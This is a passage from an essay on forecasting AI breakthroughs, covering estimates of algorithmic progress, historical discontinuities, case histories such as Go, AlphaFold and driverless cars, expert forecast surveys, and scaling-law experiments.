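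To divide the credit, Erdil and Besiroglu imagined changing an old program into a newer one by replacing one input at a time. The gain from each replacement depends on the order. For example, extra compute may help a 2020 algorithm much more than a 2012 one. They therefore averaged each input's gain over all six possible orders, a method known as the Shapley value.

| From | To | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
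|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | ResNet-50 (2015) | 65% | 35% | none added |
| AlexNet (2012) | ViT-e (2022) | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNet-50 (2015) | ViT-e (2022) | 34% | 41% | 25% |

The low share for data is weaker evidence against Wissner-Gross than it seems, because most of the programs learned from the same ImageNet photographs, so data could contribute little. In the later comparison, where the datasets did grow, data's share rises to a quarter. The estimate for algorithms is also imprecise, because the formula counts anything that improved from year to year as algorithmic progress. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given accuracy every nine months, but their range runs from 4 to 25 months. Their data start with AlexNet, the network whose success in 2012 made the field switch methods, so the data cannot explain that success.

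### Methods whose benefit grows with scale

Such estimates assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute whatever the size of the program. Suppose instead that each tenfold increase in compute cuts an old method's error by 10% and a new method's by 20%, but the new method starts with 10% more error. A researcher who tried both only at the smallest size would reject the new method. After one tenfold increase, though, it is slightly ahead, and after five its error is 0.36 against the old method's 0.59, taking the old method's starting error as 1. The old method would then need about 50,000 times as much compute to match it.

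Earlier research had estimated that better algorithms made AI training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT removed well-known improvements one at a time from a small transformer language model. Most of the improvements saved less than half of the compute. Together, all the improvements they tested, including the transformer itself, made training less than ten times more efficient at that size.

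They then compared transformers with the LSTM, the kind of network in Sutskever's translation system, at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew from a factor of 8 to a factor of 29 as the required quality rose. Extrapolating this trend to 2023 levels of compute gives a factor of 352 for the move from LSTMs to early transformers. Later models were trained on more text relative to their size, which adds a factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

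The largest model in the comparison had only 29 million weights, but the group projected the results to training runs with thousands of times more compute. An overview by Epoch AI quotes an earlier version of the study, which put the total gain at more than 20,000-fold. The revised version gives 3,360-fold, at about an eighth of the compute. The direction of the result is more reliable than its size. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports a similar pattern from tests of individual techniques. Those that had mattered most in large models did nothing for a small one or made it slightly worse.

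A method that performs poorly in a small early test may still beat its rivals later, as neural translation did. This limits how well small early results can predict breakthroughs.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author, makes a stronger version of the argument for data. They took a standard recipe for building language models and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, then trained a model with every recipe on every collection. The better text of 2025 cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, while the better recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7.

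Their result is compatible with that of Gundlach and colleagues, because the comparison starts in 2019, when the transformer was already standard. The models were also small, and small models probably gain more from clean text because they have less capacity to use on low-quality text. Patel and his co-author add that many design improvements were meant to keep very large training runs from failing, a benefit that cannot be seen in small runs. The result also doesn't support Wissner-Gross's three-year lead time. Most of the gain came from filtering web text more and more carefully, so there was no single new dataset whose release could have served as a signal.

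### A survey of technological jumps

Forecasters also need to know how often progress jumps far ahead of its trend. AI Impacts looked for such jumps across the history of technology in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020). The group picked areas where people suspected a jump, found a measure with a historical record, and compared each new data point with the earlier trend. If a measure had been rising by two units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, that would be 100 years of progress in five, or a discontinuity of 95 years.

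The group found 88 discontinuities of at least ten years in 38 trends, including 39 of at least a hundred years. It called a discontinuity robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to stand out. Ten events produced a robust discontinuity of more than a century, and another 53 produced smaller or less robust ones. Nuclear weapons, for example, added about 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per weight of explosive, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable added about 2,000 years in message speed. The group had verified only about five discontinuities when it wrote its earlier analysis.

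The group chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so its rates are upper limits for technology in general. Even so, a trend had a robust jump of more than a century's worth of progress only about once in a thousand years, or about a 1% chance in any given decade. Jumps of ten years' worth or more were much more common, and just over half of the trends had at least one.

The type of measure mattered too. The 16 trends in product features, such as building height and ship size, had a total of 32 jumps, each worth more than a century of progress. Someone who wants the world's tallest tower can pay for it. The six trends in how well a product does its job had no jumps that large. Word error rates and Elo ratings are closer to these measures of performance, though six trends are too few to prove much.

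Grace's 2013 study covers fewer subjects in more detail. She examined logic puzzles, board games, the factoring of large numbers, physics simulations, scheduling and similar problems, and machine learning. Most improvements were small, and progress was fairly smooth on a scale of years. Better algorithms contributed 50 to 100 percent as much as better hardware. Grace warned that people tend to write about problems where progress is fast, and that easily measured skills may improve faster than others.

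Her study appeared just before two of the breakthroughs in this history. She estimated that Go programs had improved by about one free move a year for three decades. In 2015 the program Crazy Stone was still about four ranks below Fan Hui, so at that rate programs would have caught up with him around 2019. AlphaGo beat him four years earlier. For machine learning, including speech and translation, she reported steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy, but added that a gain of one percentage point near 90% accuracy can be worth much more to users than the same gain near 30%. Decades of smooth progress in Go therefore made it possible to estimate the approximate date of the breakthrough, but not whether it was two years away or six.

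### Google DeepMind's argument from continuity

Google DeepMind relies on this kind of evidence in its plan for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. The plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general abilities will rise fairly smoothly, without large jumps, as compute, data and research effort increase. If so, a company can test its safety measures on each generation of models and prepare for the next. The plan does not assume that progress will be smooth over calendar time, because AI might speed up research itself.

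They give a general reason to expect continuous progress. When thousands of people work on a problem, the work splits into many parts. A sudden advance in one part helps only until another part becomes the bottleneck, and if the parts can replace each other, many small advances average out. They cite the AI Impacts survey as historical evidence and conclude that large jumps are rare. They add that average scores over many tests tend to rise predictably with compute, even when scores on single tasks do not.

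However, the AI Impacts survey measures jumps in years, while the assumption is about jumps relative to inputs, and a jump on one measure may not be a jump on the other. If a company spends ten times as much as anyone before it, progress may come years early and still match what the spending would predict. And when DeepMind removed both neural networks from AlphaGo but kept the hardware the same, the program lost over 1,400 Elo points, so the new method brought a large jump at a fixed level of compute. DeepMind's unusually large Go team could explain that jump if research effort also counts as an input. But nobody has a good measure of research effort, and if it can be used to explain any jump after the fact, the assumption becomes very hard to test.

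The survey shows that jumps equal to a century's progress are rare, but much smaller jumps can also cause problems. A government or company that needs two years to prepare for a new danger could be caught unprepared by a four-year jump. Speech recognition and translation moved only about four years ahead of their trends, and that was enough to prove confident forecasts wrong.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. The historical record may not apply after a change of paradigm, and a new training method could follow its own, steeper curve, as the transformer did. Users may discover how to get much more out of a model already on sale. Single abilities can also improve suddenly, which the paper considers tolerable because a dangerous plan usually requires many abilities at once. This is reasonable for AI in general but less reassuring for a narrow skill that is dangerous by itself,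 and speech recognition, translation and Go were all narrow skills.

### Chess and image recognition

Chess is the clearest case of steady progress. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds no jump in the Swedish Chess Computer Association's ratings between 1984 and 2018 equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. The largest, in 2008, was equal to four years (an earlier AI Impacts analysis dated it to 2007 and put it at about five years). In 2008 the association switched to faster computers just as a strong new program, Rybka 3, joined the list. Both seem to have contributed, since ratings also jumped on other lists whose hardware had not changed.

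Chess computers' ratings had risen in a fairly straight line, without a stall, and had reached the world champion's level when Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. That trend was the best indicator of the win. According to Thompson and colleagues, the Deep Blue team expected each tenfold increase in speed to add 200 Elo points and worked out how much hardware it would need to win.

Image recognition changed more suddenly. In the yearly ImageNet contest, programs had five guesses to name the main object in a photograph. The winner's error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 AlexNet, a deep convolutional network from the University of Toronto, reached 16.4%. That gain would have taken almost four years at the previous year's pace, so AlexNet came about three years early, or about four years early on a logarithmic scale of errors. AI Impacts also finds a jump of less than ten years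 on every scale it tried, though two earlier contests are barely enough to establish a trend.

Several signs, some of them recent, preceded the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition. ImageNet had supplied a large collection of labelled photographs. Deep networks had just beaten Gaussian mixtures in speech recognition, partly thanks to graphics processors. In 2011 a group in Switzerland used such processors to train a convolutional network that recognised German traffic signs better than people did, which gave forecasters who knew of the result about a year's warning.

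### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. Every two years since 1994, the CASP contest has asked teams to predict protein shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. Scores run from 0 to 100, and the organisers consider about 90 comparable to a laboratory measurement. On the hardest proteins, which have no known relative to copy from, the best team's typical score stayed at around 40 or below from 2006 to 2016. DeepMind's program AlphaFold reached about 59 in 2018, and its successor AlphaFold 2 reached 87 in 2020.

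Protein structure prediction had truly stalled, and it then jumped further than any of the other cases. Even if we generously assume that the earlier pace was one point a year, AlphaFold made 19 years of progress in two years, and AlphaFold 2 made another 28 in the next two. Both jumps exceed the ten-year threshold that AI Impacts uses.

Computing power does not explain the jump in protein structure prediction scores from 40 to 87. Thompson and colleagues found that scores rose 6.7 points for each tenfold increase in computing. At that rate, the jump would take ten million times as much computing, but AlphaFold 2 trained for a few weeks on hardware equivalent to one or two hundred graphics processors. The comparison is rough because the two sets of scores may not cover the same proteins.

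The best early sign was progress on part of the problem, predicting which parts of a protein chain touch each other once it has folded. Teams had begun to use deep networks for this, and between the contests of 2014 and 2016 the best team's share of correct predictions rose from 27% to 47%. The main score hardly moved in that time, and anyone who followed only that score would have seen no progress until 2018. The signs were plain from that year, two years before the breakthrough, when a company with ample money and an earlier success in Go set a record by a wide margin.

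### Driverless cars

Driverless cars showed much the same signs, and showed them earlier. In DARPA's 2004 race across the Mojave Desert, the best car covered about 7 miles of a roughly 150-mile course. A year later, five cars finished a similar course, and in 2007 six completed a race through mock city streets with traffic. Google hired several of the leading engineers, started its own project in 2009 and announced the next year that its cars had driven 140,000 miles with little human help. In 2012 its co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to use such cars within five years. Ford promised in 2016 to have cars without steering wheels in service by 2021.

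None of this happened on time. Google's project, by then a separate company called Waymo, didn't offer driverless rides to the general public until October 2020, in the suburbs of Phoenix. It took several more years to reach other large cities. Ford shut down its project in 2022.

The early results were real, but self-driving cars were much further from being usable than those results suggested. According to Google's reports to the state of California, a human had to take over from the computer about once every 1,200 miles in 2015. That improved to once every 5,100 miles in 2016, but only 5,600 in 2017 and about 11,000 in 2018. American drivers have a police-recorded crash about once every half a million miles, and a fatal one about once every 90 million. Many of the takeovers would not have ended in a crash, but a car that needs help every few thousand miles still needs a driver. The fourfold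 gain in 2016 could easily have persuaded someone that the remaining gap would close in three or four years.

People could use a mediocre speech recogniser while it improved, but a slightly unreliable driverless car has few uses. The harm an error could do was also known in advance, so a careful forecaster could have given less weight to promising signs for driverless cars than for translation.

### How often the signs misled

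These cases allow a rough count. Here, a warning means that a new method has set or nearly set a record on a public test and that a large company has assigned staff to work on it. A warning was misleading if no breakthrough followed within five years. The count excludes chess because progress there never stalled.

| Capability | Warning complete | Breakthrough within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical translation at IBM | 1993 | no |
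| Driverless cars | 2010 | no |
| Speech recognition | 2010 | yes |
| Medical advice from Watson | 2011 | no |
| Image recognition | 2013 | yes |
| Neural translation | 2014 | yes |
| Go | 2014 | yes |
| Protein structure | 2018 | yes |

Three of the eight warnings misled. The result depends somewhat on the details of the rule. With a window of ten years, driverless cars narrowly count as a success and the number falls to two. Without the requirement for a large company, Monte Carlo tree search in 2006 becomes another false alarm, because programs still needed nine years to beat a professional, making it four out of nine. With only eight cases, the true share of misleading warnings could be anywhere between about 15% and 70%, even if the cases were a random sample.

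These cases are not a random sample, because people easily forget a failure unless it was expensive and public, as with driverless cars. If people have forgotten one false alarm for each one they remember, six out of eleven warnings were false alarms.

The earlier arithmetic for speech recognition supports the same conclusion. It assumed that such a warning also appears in one in ten of the fields that stay stalled, in which case 68% of warnings mislead. For that share to fall to three in eight, the warning would have to appear in only about 3% of those fields, which seems too low given how often companies take up a promising method. A reasonable estimate is therefore that 40% to 70% of such warnings misled. On that estimate, a complete warning raises the chance of a breakthrough within five years from about 5% to between 30% and 60%.

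## What experts predicted before and after the breakthroughs

Experts know things that a count of records and company projects leaves out, such as which results other laboratories have failed to repeat and what their colleagues will try next, so their forecasts could give better warning of a breakthrough than the public signs. Speech recognition is the best test of this, because its researchers have answered the same questions every six years since 1997.

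### Five surveys of speech researchers

*Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* (Moore and Marxer, 2023) combines all five surveys of attendees at a regular workshop on speech recognition. In each survey, attendees give the year in which they expect each of a list of statements to come true, or answer "never". Twelve statements have appeared every time, including that voice recognition is common in homes and that a computer can chat on the telephone for ten minutes without the other person realising it is a computer.

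| Survey | Respondents | Median wait for the twelve statements | "Never" | Machines match the average human transcriber | Most systems abandon hidden Markov models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 81 | 13 years | 17% | 2020 | not asked |
| 2003 | 105 | 17 years | 22% | 2030 | 2040 |
| 2009 | 127 | 19 years | 28% | 2035 | 2033 |
| 2015 | 61 | 10 years | 17% | 2030 | 2025 |
| 2021 | 21 | 9 years | 2% | 2030 | 2025 |

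The 1997 answers were so discouraging that the researchers agreed not to publish them, because they feared the effect on funding agencies. In the twelve years from 1997 to 2009, the median expected date moved eighteen years later, from 2010 to 2028. Pessimism peaked in 2009, the year the Toronto group got its first result with deep networks.

Two odd statements inflate the share of "never" answers: that the world will need no more speech research, and that people will miss work because they are hoarse from talking to computers. Without those two, the average share of "never" answers was 8% in 1997, 13% in 2003, 17% in 2009, 8% in 2015 and under 1% in 2021. More than half of the rise from 2003 to 2009 comes from one statement about booking flights by voice over the telephone. In their report on the first four surveys, Moore and Marxer explain that respondents thought websites were better for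 this, so part of the pessimism in 2009 was about demand rather than the technology.

Between 2003 and 2009, respondents' answers about methods moved in the right direction, unlike their answers about products. The share who thought that most recognisers would never abandon hidden Markov models fell from 41% to 29%, and the share who said the same of n-grams fell from 47% to 35%. By the mid-2020s, leading systems such as Whisper used neither method. The change in opinion was still a weak sign, because with about a hundred respondents each time, a fall of twelve points could just about be chance.

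In 2009 the median survey respondent expected machines to match the average human transcriber in 2035. In 2015 the median forecast was 2030, with answers ranging from 2013 to 2136. Microsoft announced parity on Switchboard in 2016, but the median was still 2030 in 2021. The survey statement didn't specify a test, and respondents probably had accents, noise and overlapping voices in mind, where machines were still well behind. If so, they were right to ignore the parity claim. The best systems had caught up with human listeners on noisy English by 2025, so 2030 now looks slightly late for English and may be about right for other languages.

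For products, the more pessimistic forecasts were more accurate. In 1997 the median respondent expected voice recognition to be common in homes by 2007, which was far too early. In 2009 the median prediction was 2020, and by then millions of households had a smart speaker.

Confidence returned between 2009 and 2015. Moore and Marxer suggest two causes, the launch of Apple's voice assistant Siri in 2011 and the spread of deep learning. Both had reached customers before the 2015 survey, so the survey detected the change of opinion only after the new products had appeared, and about a year before the parity result. The surveys were six years apart, so they don't show when in that period researchers changed their minds. The further change in 2021 is based on only 21 respondents. If 10% of the field would still have answered "never" to a statement, a sample that small would have missed all of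 them about one time in nine.

### Forecasts and bets about Go

No comparable survey exists for Go, though many people have written as if one did. When DeepMind announced AlphaGo, Silver and Hassabis wrote that experts had expected a win over a professional to take at least another ten years. The best-known such forecast came from Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone. In spring 2014, a journalist asked him when a program would win without free moves. He answered "maybe ten years", but added that he did not like making predictions. AlphaGo did it about a year and a half later.

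In a comment on *The Mystery of Go* (2014), a blog post that quotes the interview, a reader named Alex Lamb asked whether anyone had tried deep neural networks with reinforcement learning on Go. The approach was much like the one AlphaGo later used, but Lamb added that it would not match the best programs.

An older forecast was even gloomier. In *Notch one more for computers*, Wei quotes Piet Hut's prediction, from the New York Times of July 1997, that it might take "a hundred years" or more for a computer to beat people at Go. Hut was an astrophysicist who enjoyed the game but did not write Go programs.

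Programmers were more hopeful in 1997. According to Ball, Darren Cook asked computer Go enthusiasts that year when programs would reach strong amateur level and when they would beat the world champion. John Tromp, a researcher and strong amateur player, thought the answers too optimistic and bet Cook $1,000 that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011. Cook waited until 2010 and chose Many Faces of Go, which lost 4–0. Tromp lost 3–1 to another program, Zen, in January 2012. Zen already held a 3 dan rank on the KGS server in 2010, so Cook might well have won the bet if he had chosen it.

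Feng-Hsiung Hsu, one of the builders of Deep Blue, gave the most detailed forecast. In IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007), he wrote that the brute-force method that had worked in chess could produce a Go machine of world-champion strength within ten years. He expected modern chips to make a single processor 100 times as fast as all of Deep Blue, 480 such processors to add another factor of 100, and ten more years of chip progress to add a third. The machine would then examine over 100 trillion positions per second, roughly a million times Deep Blue's speed. Skipping unpromising lines would keep the tree of moves no larger than in chess, and the program would store its analysis of local fights and reuse it.

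Hsu got the date right, since AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in 2017. But his reasoning was wrong. AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had, and it relied on Monte Carlo tree search, which Hsu had said would play no significant role. A critic of his article, in *Can the Game of Go Be Cracked by Brute Force?*, called Monte Carlo search "obviously" the most promising direction. The critic anticipated the next nine years better than Hsu did but gave no date that anyone remembers.

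Opinion changed quickly once deep networks could predict expert moves. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, MIT Technology Review ran a headline in December 2014 that neural networks "Look Set to Thrash" the best human players. On 6 January 2015 Miles Brundage predicted that DeepMind would probably make big progress on Go within two years, which he later explained on his blog was based on the paper by Maddison and colleagues. The same month, he asked Michael Bowling, whose group had just solved a simple form of poker, how long superhuman Go would take. Bowling said five years at most.

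### Extending a trend or trusting a hunch

Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote the Go program Aya, extended the ratings trend in 2011 and concluded that programs would overtake people in four years. He was one year off. A rough version of his calculation also gives 2015. Zen gained four ranks between 2009 and 2012, and in March 2012 it beat a top professional after receiving four free moves. That left about four ranks to gain, which would take three years at the same pace.

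Zen gained only one rank in the next three years, which left about three to go. Extending that pace in 2015 would have given a date of about 2024, which was too late. Yamashita came so close partly because a new method appeared in time to make up for a slowdown he had not foreseen.

Extending a trend can also fail because the forecaster picks the wrong trend. In August 2008 the Go program MoGo beat the professional Myungwan Kim with nine free moves. One of its programmers said that doubling MoGo's computing power gave it a 63% win rate against its former self, which Bob Hearn, a researcher at Dartmouth College, took to be worth half a free move. Kim thought that a game with eight free moves would be hard, so Hearn calculated that MoGo needed sixteen doublings to catch up with Kim, or 32 years at two years per doubling. This was surprisingly long to Hearn, whose intuition was that ten years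 seemed reasonable. He noted that his calculation left out better programming, but guessed that this would save only about a decade. Over the following years, the program Zen improved more than five times as fast as his hardware trend.

| Date | Forecaster | Basis | Forecast for beating professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Hut | intuition | 2097 or later |
| 2007 | Hsu | plan for a faster chess-style machine | by 2017 |
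| 2008 | Hearn | hardware trend only | 2040 |
| 2008 | Hearn | intuition | 2018 |
| 2011 | Yamashita | trend in playing strength | 2015 |
| 2014 | Coulom | intuition | 2024 |
| January 2015 | Bowling | judgement, after the first deep-network results | by 2020 |

The forecasts define success slightly differently, but AlphaGo met every definition between October 2015 and May 2017. In these forecasts, extending trends did not clearly beat intuition. The best forecast (Yamashita's) and the second-worst (Hearn's) both extended a trend, but Yamashita measured playing strength directly while Hearn measured only one of its causes. Seven forecasts are also too few to rank methods, especially since people tend to remember forecasts that turned out very good or very bad.

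Go players tried shorter forecasts with mixed success. In June 2011, 30 of them voted in *Computers reach 5d on KGS* (2011) on when a program would steadily hold 6 dan. Half chose between six months and a year, and by the following March players were celebrating a program's rise to that rank. In the next poll, in *Computers reach 6d on KGS*, 22 of 27 voters expected 7 dan within two years. The program Zen reached that level almost four years later, and only briefly. Just as progress was beginning to slow, one player remarked in the same discussion that many had once expected programs to reach the dan ranks and then stall, "but it just hasn't happened".

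### Surveys of AI researchers since 2016

Shortly after the Lee Sedol match in 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 researchers who had published at the two main machine learning conferences (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2018). Respondents expected that in about eight years machines would transcribe accented speech in noise as well as a typical person and translate as well as a bilingual amateur. Both forecasts were close for major languages. Neural methods were already working at the time of the survey, so respondents mainly had to judge how fast those methods would improve.

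The experts did worse on tasks that no existing method was close to solving. Their median forecast for matching the best entrants in the Putnam, an American student mathematics contest, was about 34 years, but a Chinese model beat the best human score on a past paper nine years later. They were also sometimes too optimistic, expecting robots to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022.

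In 2016, AI researchers' median forecast for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061. When the question was about automating every occupation, which sounds like much the same thing, the median was 2138. Because of that 77-year gap, neither date deserves much trust, but different answers to the same question over time could still show a change in researchers' views. In 2022, the median for the first wording was 2060, almost the same as in 2016, even though large language models had appeared in between. A year later, in a survey of 2,778 respondents, it was 2047. The 2023 survey was the first since the release of ChatGPT, so researchers changed their forecasts after the public had noticed the same progress.

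Researchers closer to the newest systems may change their minds earlier. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Those at leading AI companies took explosive progress more seriously than academics did. The companies' researchers may know more, or they may have joined because they already believed it. The interviews can't show which, because only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part, and ten of them came through personal contacts and recommendations. Half of the 20 who gave a clear view expected companies to reserve models that can do AI research for internal use. If they do, outside experts will have less evidence than the Go programmers had in December 2014.

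### Forecasts that somebody scored

Few forecasters go back and check. Brundage did so for his predictions for 2017, using the Brier score, which is the average of

(probability given − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Brundage scored 0.22. He had read three of his forecasts, on Atari games, off a graph of past results. All three came true, and by the formula they average 0.12. The other eight average about 0.25, no better than tossing a coin.

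Brundage noted, however, that programs reached the median Atari score he had predicted only by using far more computing power than earlier ones. With similar resources, the best program reached 223% of the human level, compared with the 400% to 500% he had predicted. The trend continued because people spent more on computing, so a forecaster who extrapolates it also assumes that spending will keep rising. All four of his failed forecasts were too optimistic, including one that speech recognition would be essentially solved by the end of 2017.

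More recent forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked for predictions about AI from AI specialists and from superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. One outcome it scored in 2025 was an AI's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad that July. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the specialists 8.6%.

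Benjamin Todd came to a similar conclusion about 18 months of forecasts in "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it" (October 2026). Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd was more optimistic than most, yet he predicted a score of 32% on a hard mathematics benchmark where models reached 94%.

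These results are less independent than they look. If AI as a whole advances faster than expected for a year and a half, nearly every forecast made at the start will be too low, so the whole set should count as only one or two surprises. Company leaders' forecasts also looked good in a period of fast progress, but the same people were wrong about driverless cars. Still, superforecasters have now underestimated AI progress in two separate exercises. They usually start from how often similar things happened in the past, which works well for elections and wars but makes them slow to accept a rapid change in technology.

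### The argument that no alarm will sound

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky drew a stronger conclusion from such failures in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He began with a 1960s psychology experiment in which smoke seeped into a room where students were filling in forms. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, but only 10% did when they sat with two actors who ignored it. People look to others to decide whether there is an emergency, and they don't want to seem foolish. Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm solves this because everyone then knows that it is acceptable to leave.

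Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that no event will make people agree that artificial general intelligence is close. There may be plenty of signs, but people will always be able to dispute what they mean. He didn't expect experts to settle the matter, because they judge how far off a goal is by how hard their own work feels, and it feels hard until shortly before they succeed. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and the two of them flew in 1903. At a conference in 2017, Yudkowsky asked a panel of prominent researchers to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one said that programs would not get from 50% or 60% to 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to. The forecast held only narrowly, since programs passed 90% before the end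 of 2019.

AlphaGo supports Yudkowsky's point that people can disagree about whether a result is a warning sign. In January 2016 he called it a sign that little time might remain before artificial general intelligence, while Brundage concluded that hardware, staff and data explained much of the result. Yudkowsky had also misjudged Go, and later wrote that he had lost money betting against the speed of AlphaGo's progress.

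His historical examples are weaker because he chose inventors who later succeeded, and nobody collects pessimistic remarks from those who failed. The speech researchers of 1997 were too optimistic about voice recognition in the home, so working on a problem does not always make people think a solution is further away than it is.

Grace replied to the essay in *Beyond Fire Alarms* (2021). She doubted that real fire alarms work mainly by sparing people embarrassment, and pointed out that groups often act on dangers that have no alarm, by arguing over the evidence until enough of them are convinced. Later events partly support her. In May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Opinion had changed publicly well before the arrival of any system that everyone accepts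 as generally intelligent. But this change did not produce agreement on what to do, and Yudkowsky had claimed only that no sign would. A more practical reply is to decide in advance which test results will count as an alarm, as some AI companies have tried to do for dangerous capabilities.

### Whether pessimism is worth anything

Expert pessimism alone is almost useless for predicting whether a breakthrough is near. Speech researchers surveyed in 1997, 2003 and 2009 were pessimistic each time, but only the 2009 survey came shortly before a breakthrough. The falling price of computing has the same limitation, since prices fell whether or not a breakthrough was near.

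A change of opinion is more informative, but it often comes late. Speech researchers had changed their minds by 2015, when the new products were already on sale, and AI researchers in general did so after ChatGPT. People who followed computer Go changed their minds early, nine months before AlphaGo first beat a professional, because they had read a specific paper. A forecaster who had read the same paper would have gained little from asking them. Their opinion is most useful to outsiders who cannot judge the evidence themselves, and it matters whom those outsiders ask. In January 2015, people who had seen the new results were a much better guide than a general survey of the field would have been.

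Pessimists' reasons were more useful than the dates they predicted. Moore argued in 2003 that the existing method of speech recognition would need an impossible amount of data. In *Provocative Question* in 2012, a Go player told Althofer that he had trouble seeing how Monte Carlo tree search could ever play like a top professional. Both were right about the methods they discussed, but their objections didn't apply to programs that worked differently. Someone who remembered the Go player's doubt would have known in December 2014 why a network that recognised good moves without searching ahead was important.

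## Experiments on when abilities appear as models and data grow

Methods, data and computers all changed at once in speech recognition, translation and Go, so the case histories can't fully separate their effects. In an experiment, researchers can change one factor and hold the others fixed.

### Learning curves and scaling laws

In 2001 most researchers in language processing compared their methods on collections of a million words or less. Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, tested whether the results of such comparisons stay the same with more text. They worked at Microsoft, wanted a better grammar checker, and were unsure whether to look for a new method or give an old one more data. They trained four simple methods to choose between words that people confuse, such as "then" and "than". Any well-edited text supplies the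 right answers, so training data cost nothing. They used up to a billion words, a thousand times as much as anyone had used for this task.

All four methods were still improving at a billion words. In one set of tests, a thousandfold increase in text cut the error rate from 3.8% to 1.2% for "then" and "than", and from 18% to 10% for "among" and "between". The methods ranked differently at a million words than at a billion. Letting several methods vote helped on small collections but reduced accuracy on the largest. Tests on the usual million words could therefore favour the wrong method, as small tests of neural translation later did.

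Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, measured such curves for neural networks at the Chinese company Baidu, using about 50 years of graphics-processor time. They trained networks on ever larger parts of a dataset, roughly doubling the amount each time, and looked for the best network size at each step. Their results fit a scaling law of the form

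error = a × N^(−b) + c

where N is the amount of training data, a sets the overall level of the curve, b sets how steeply it falls, and c is the error that remains however much data the network gets. When the error is far above c, each doubling of the data removes the same proportion of it. The last two columns of the table follow from b if c is zero.

| Task | b | Error removed per doubling | Data needed to halve the error |
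|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, one guess | 0.309 | 19% | 9 times as much |
| Speech recognition | 0.299 | 19% | 10 times as much |
| German-to-English translation | 0.128 | 8% | 225 times as much |
| Predicting the next word | 0.066 | 4% | almost 40,000 times as much |

For next-word prediction, the "error" is the loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the word that actually came next. The choice of score affects b, which rose from 0.309 to 0.488 when the image networks had five guesses instead of one.

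Suppose a speech recogniser gets 22% of words wrong after 100 hours of training speech, 12% after 1,000 hours and 7% after 10,000. The first tenfold increase removed 10 points and the next removed 5, so each one halves the part of the error that data can remove. That gives 10^(−b) = 0.5, or b = 0.30. The removable part at 100 hours must be 20 points, since halving it removed 10, and the remaining 2 points are c. In percent,

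error = 80 × N^(−0.30) + 2

At 100,000 hours this gives 4.5%, and the recogniser reaches 5% at about 55,000 hours.

But if the last measurement had been 7.5% instead of 7%, the same steps would give a c of 3.8%, and the recogniser would need about 265,000 hours of recordings to reach 5%. A company that doubles its recordings every year would get there in two and a half years on the first estimate and almost five on the second. An error of half a percentage point in one test shifts the forecast by more than two years, even though the formula is exactly right in both cases.

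The formula also doesn't apply everywhere. With fewer than about 25 pictures of each kind of object, Baidu's image networks did little better than guessing. Networks can also be too small to benefit from more data. A speech network with 1.7 million weights stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours, while larger networks kept improving. A flat curve may therefore mean that the task has reached its limit, but too little data or too small a network can also cause one.

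Hestness and colleagues compared neural networks of the same period and found that better designs lowered the whole curve but left b unchanged. Small tests reliably identify the best method when this holds, because the curves never cross. But the curves for the older methods that Banko and Brill tested did cross, and Gundlach and colleagues later found that the transformer's advantage over earlier networks grows with scale.

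### The dispute over emergent abilities

Scaling laws predict loss well, but forecasters usually want to know whether a model will be able to do a particular task. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of tasks on which language models seemed to improve suddenly. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it.

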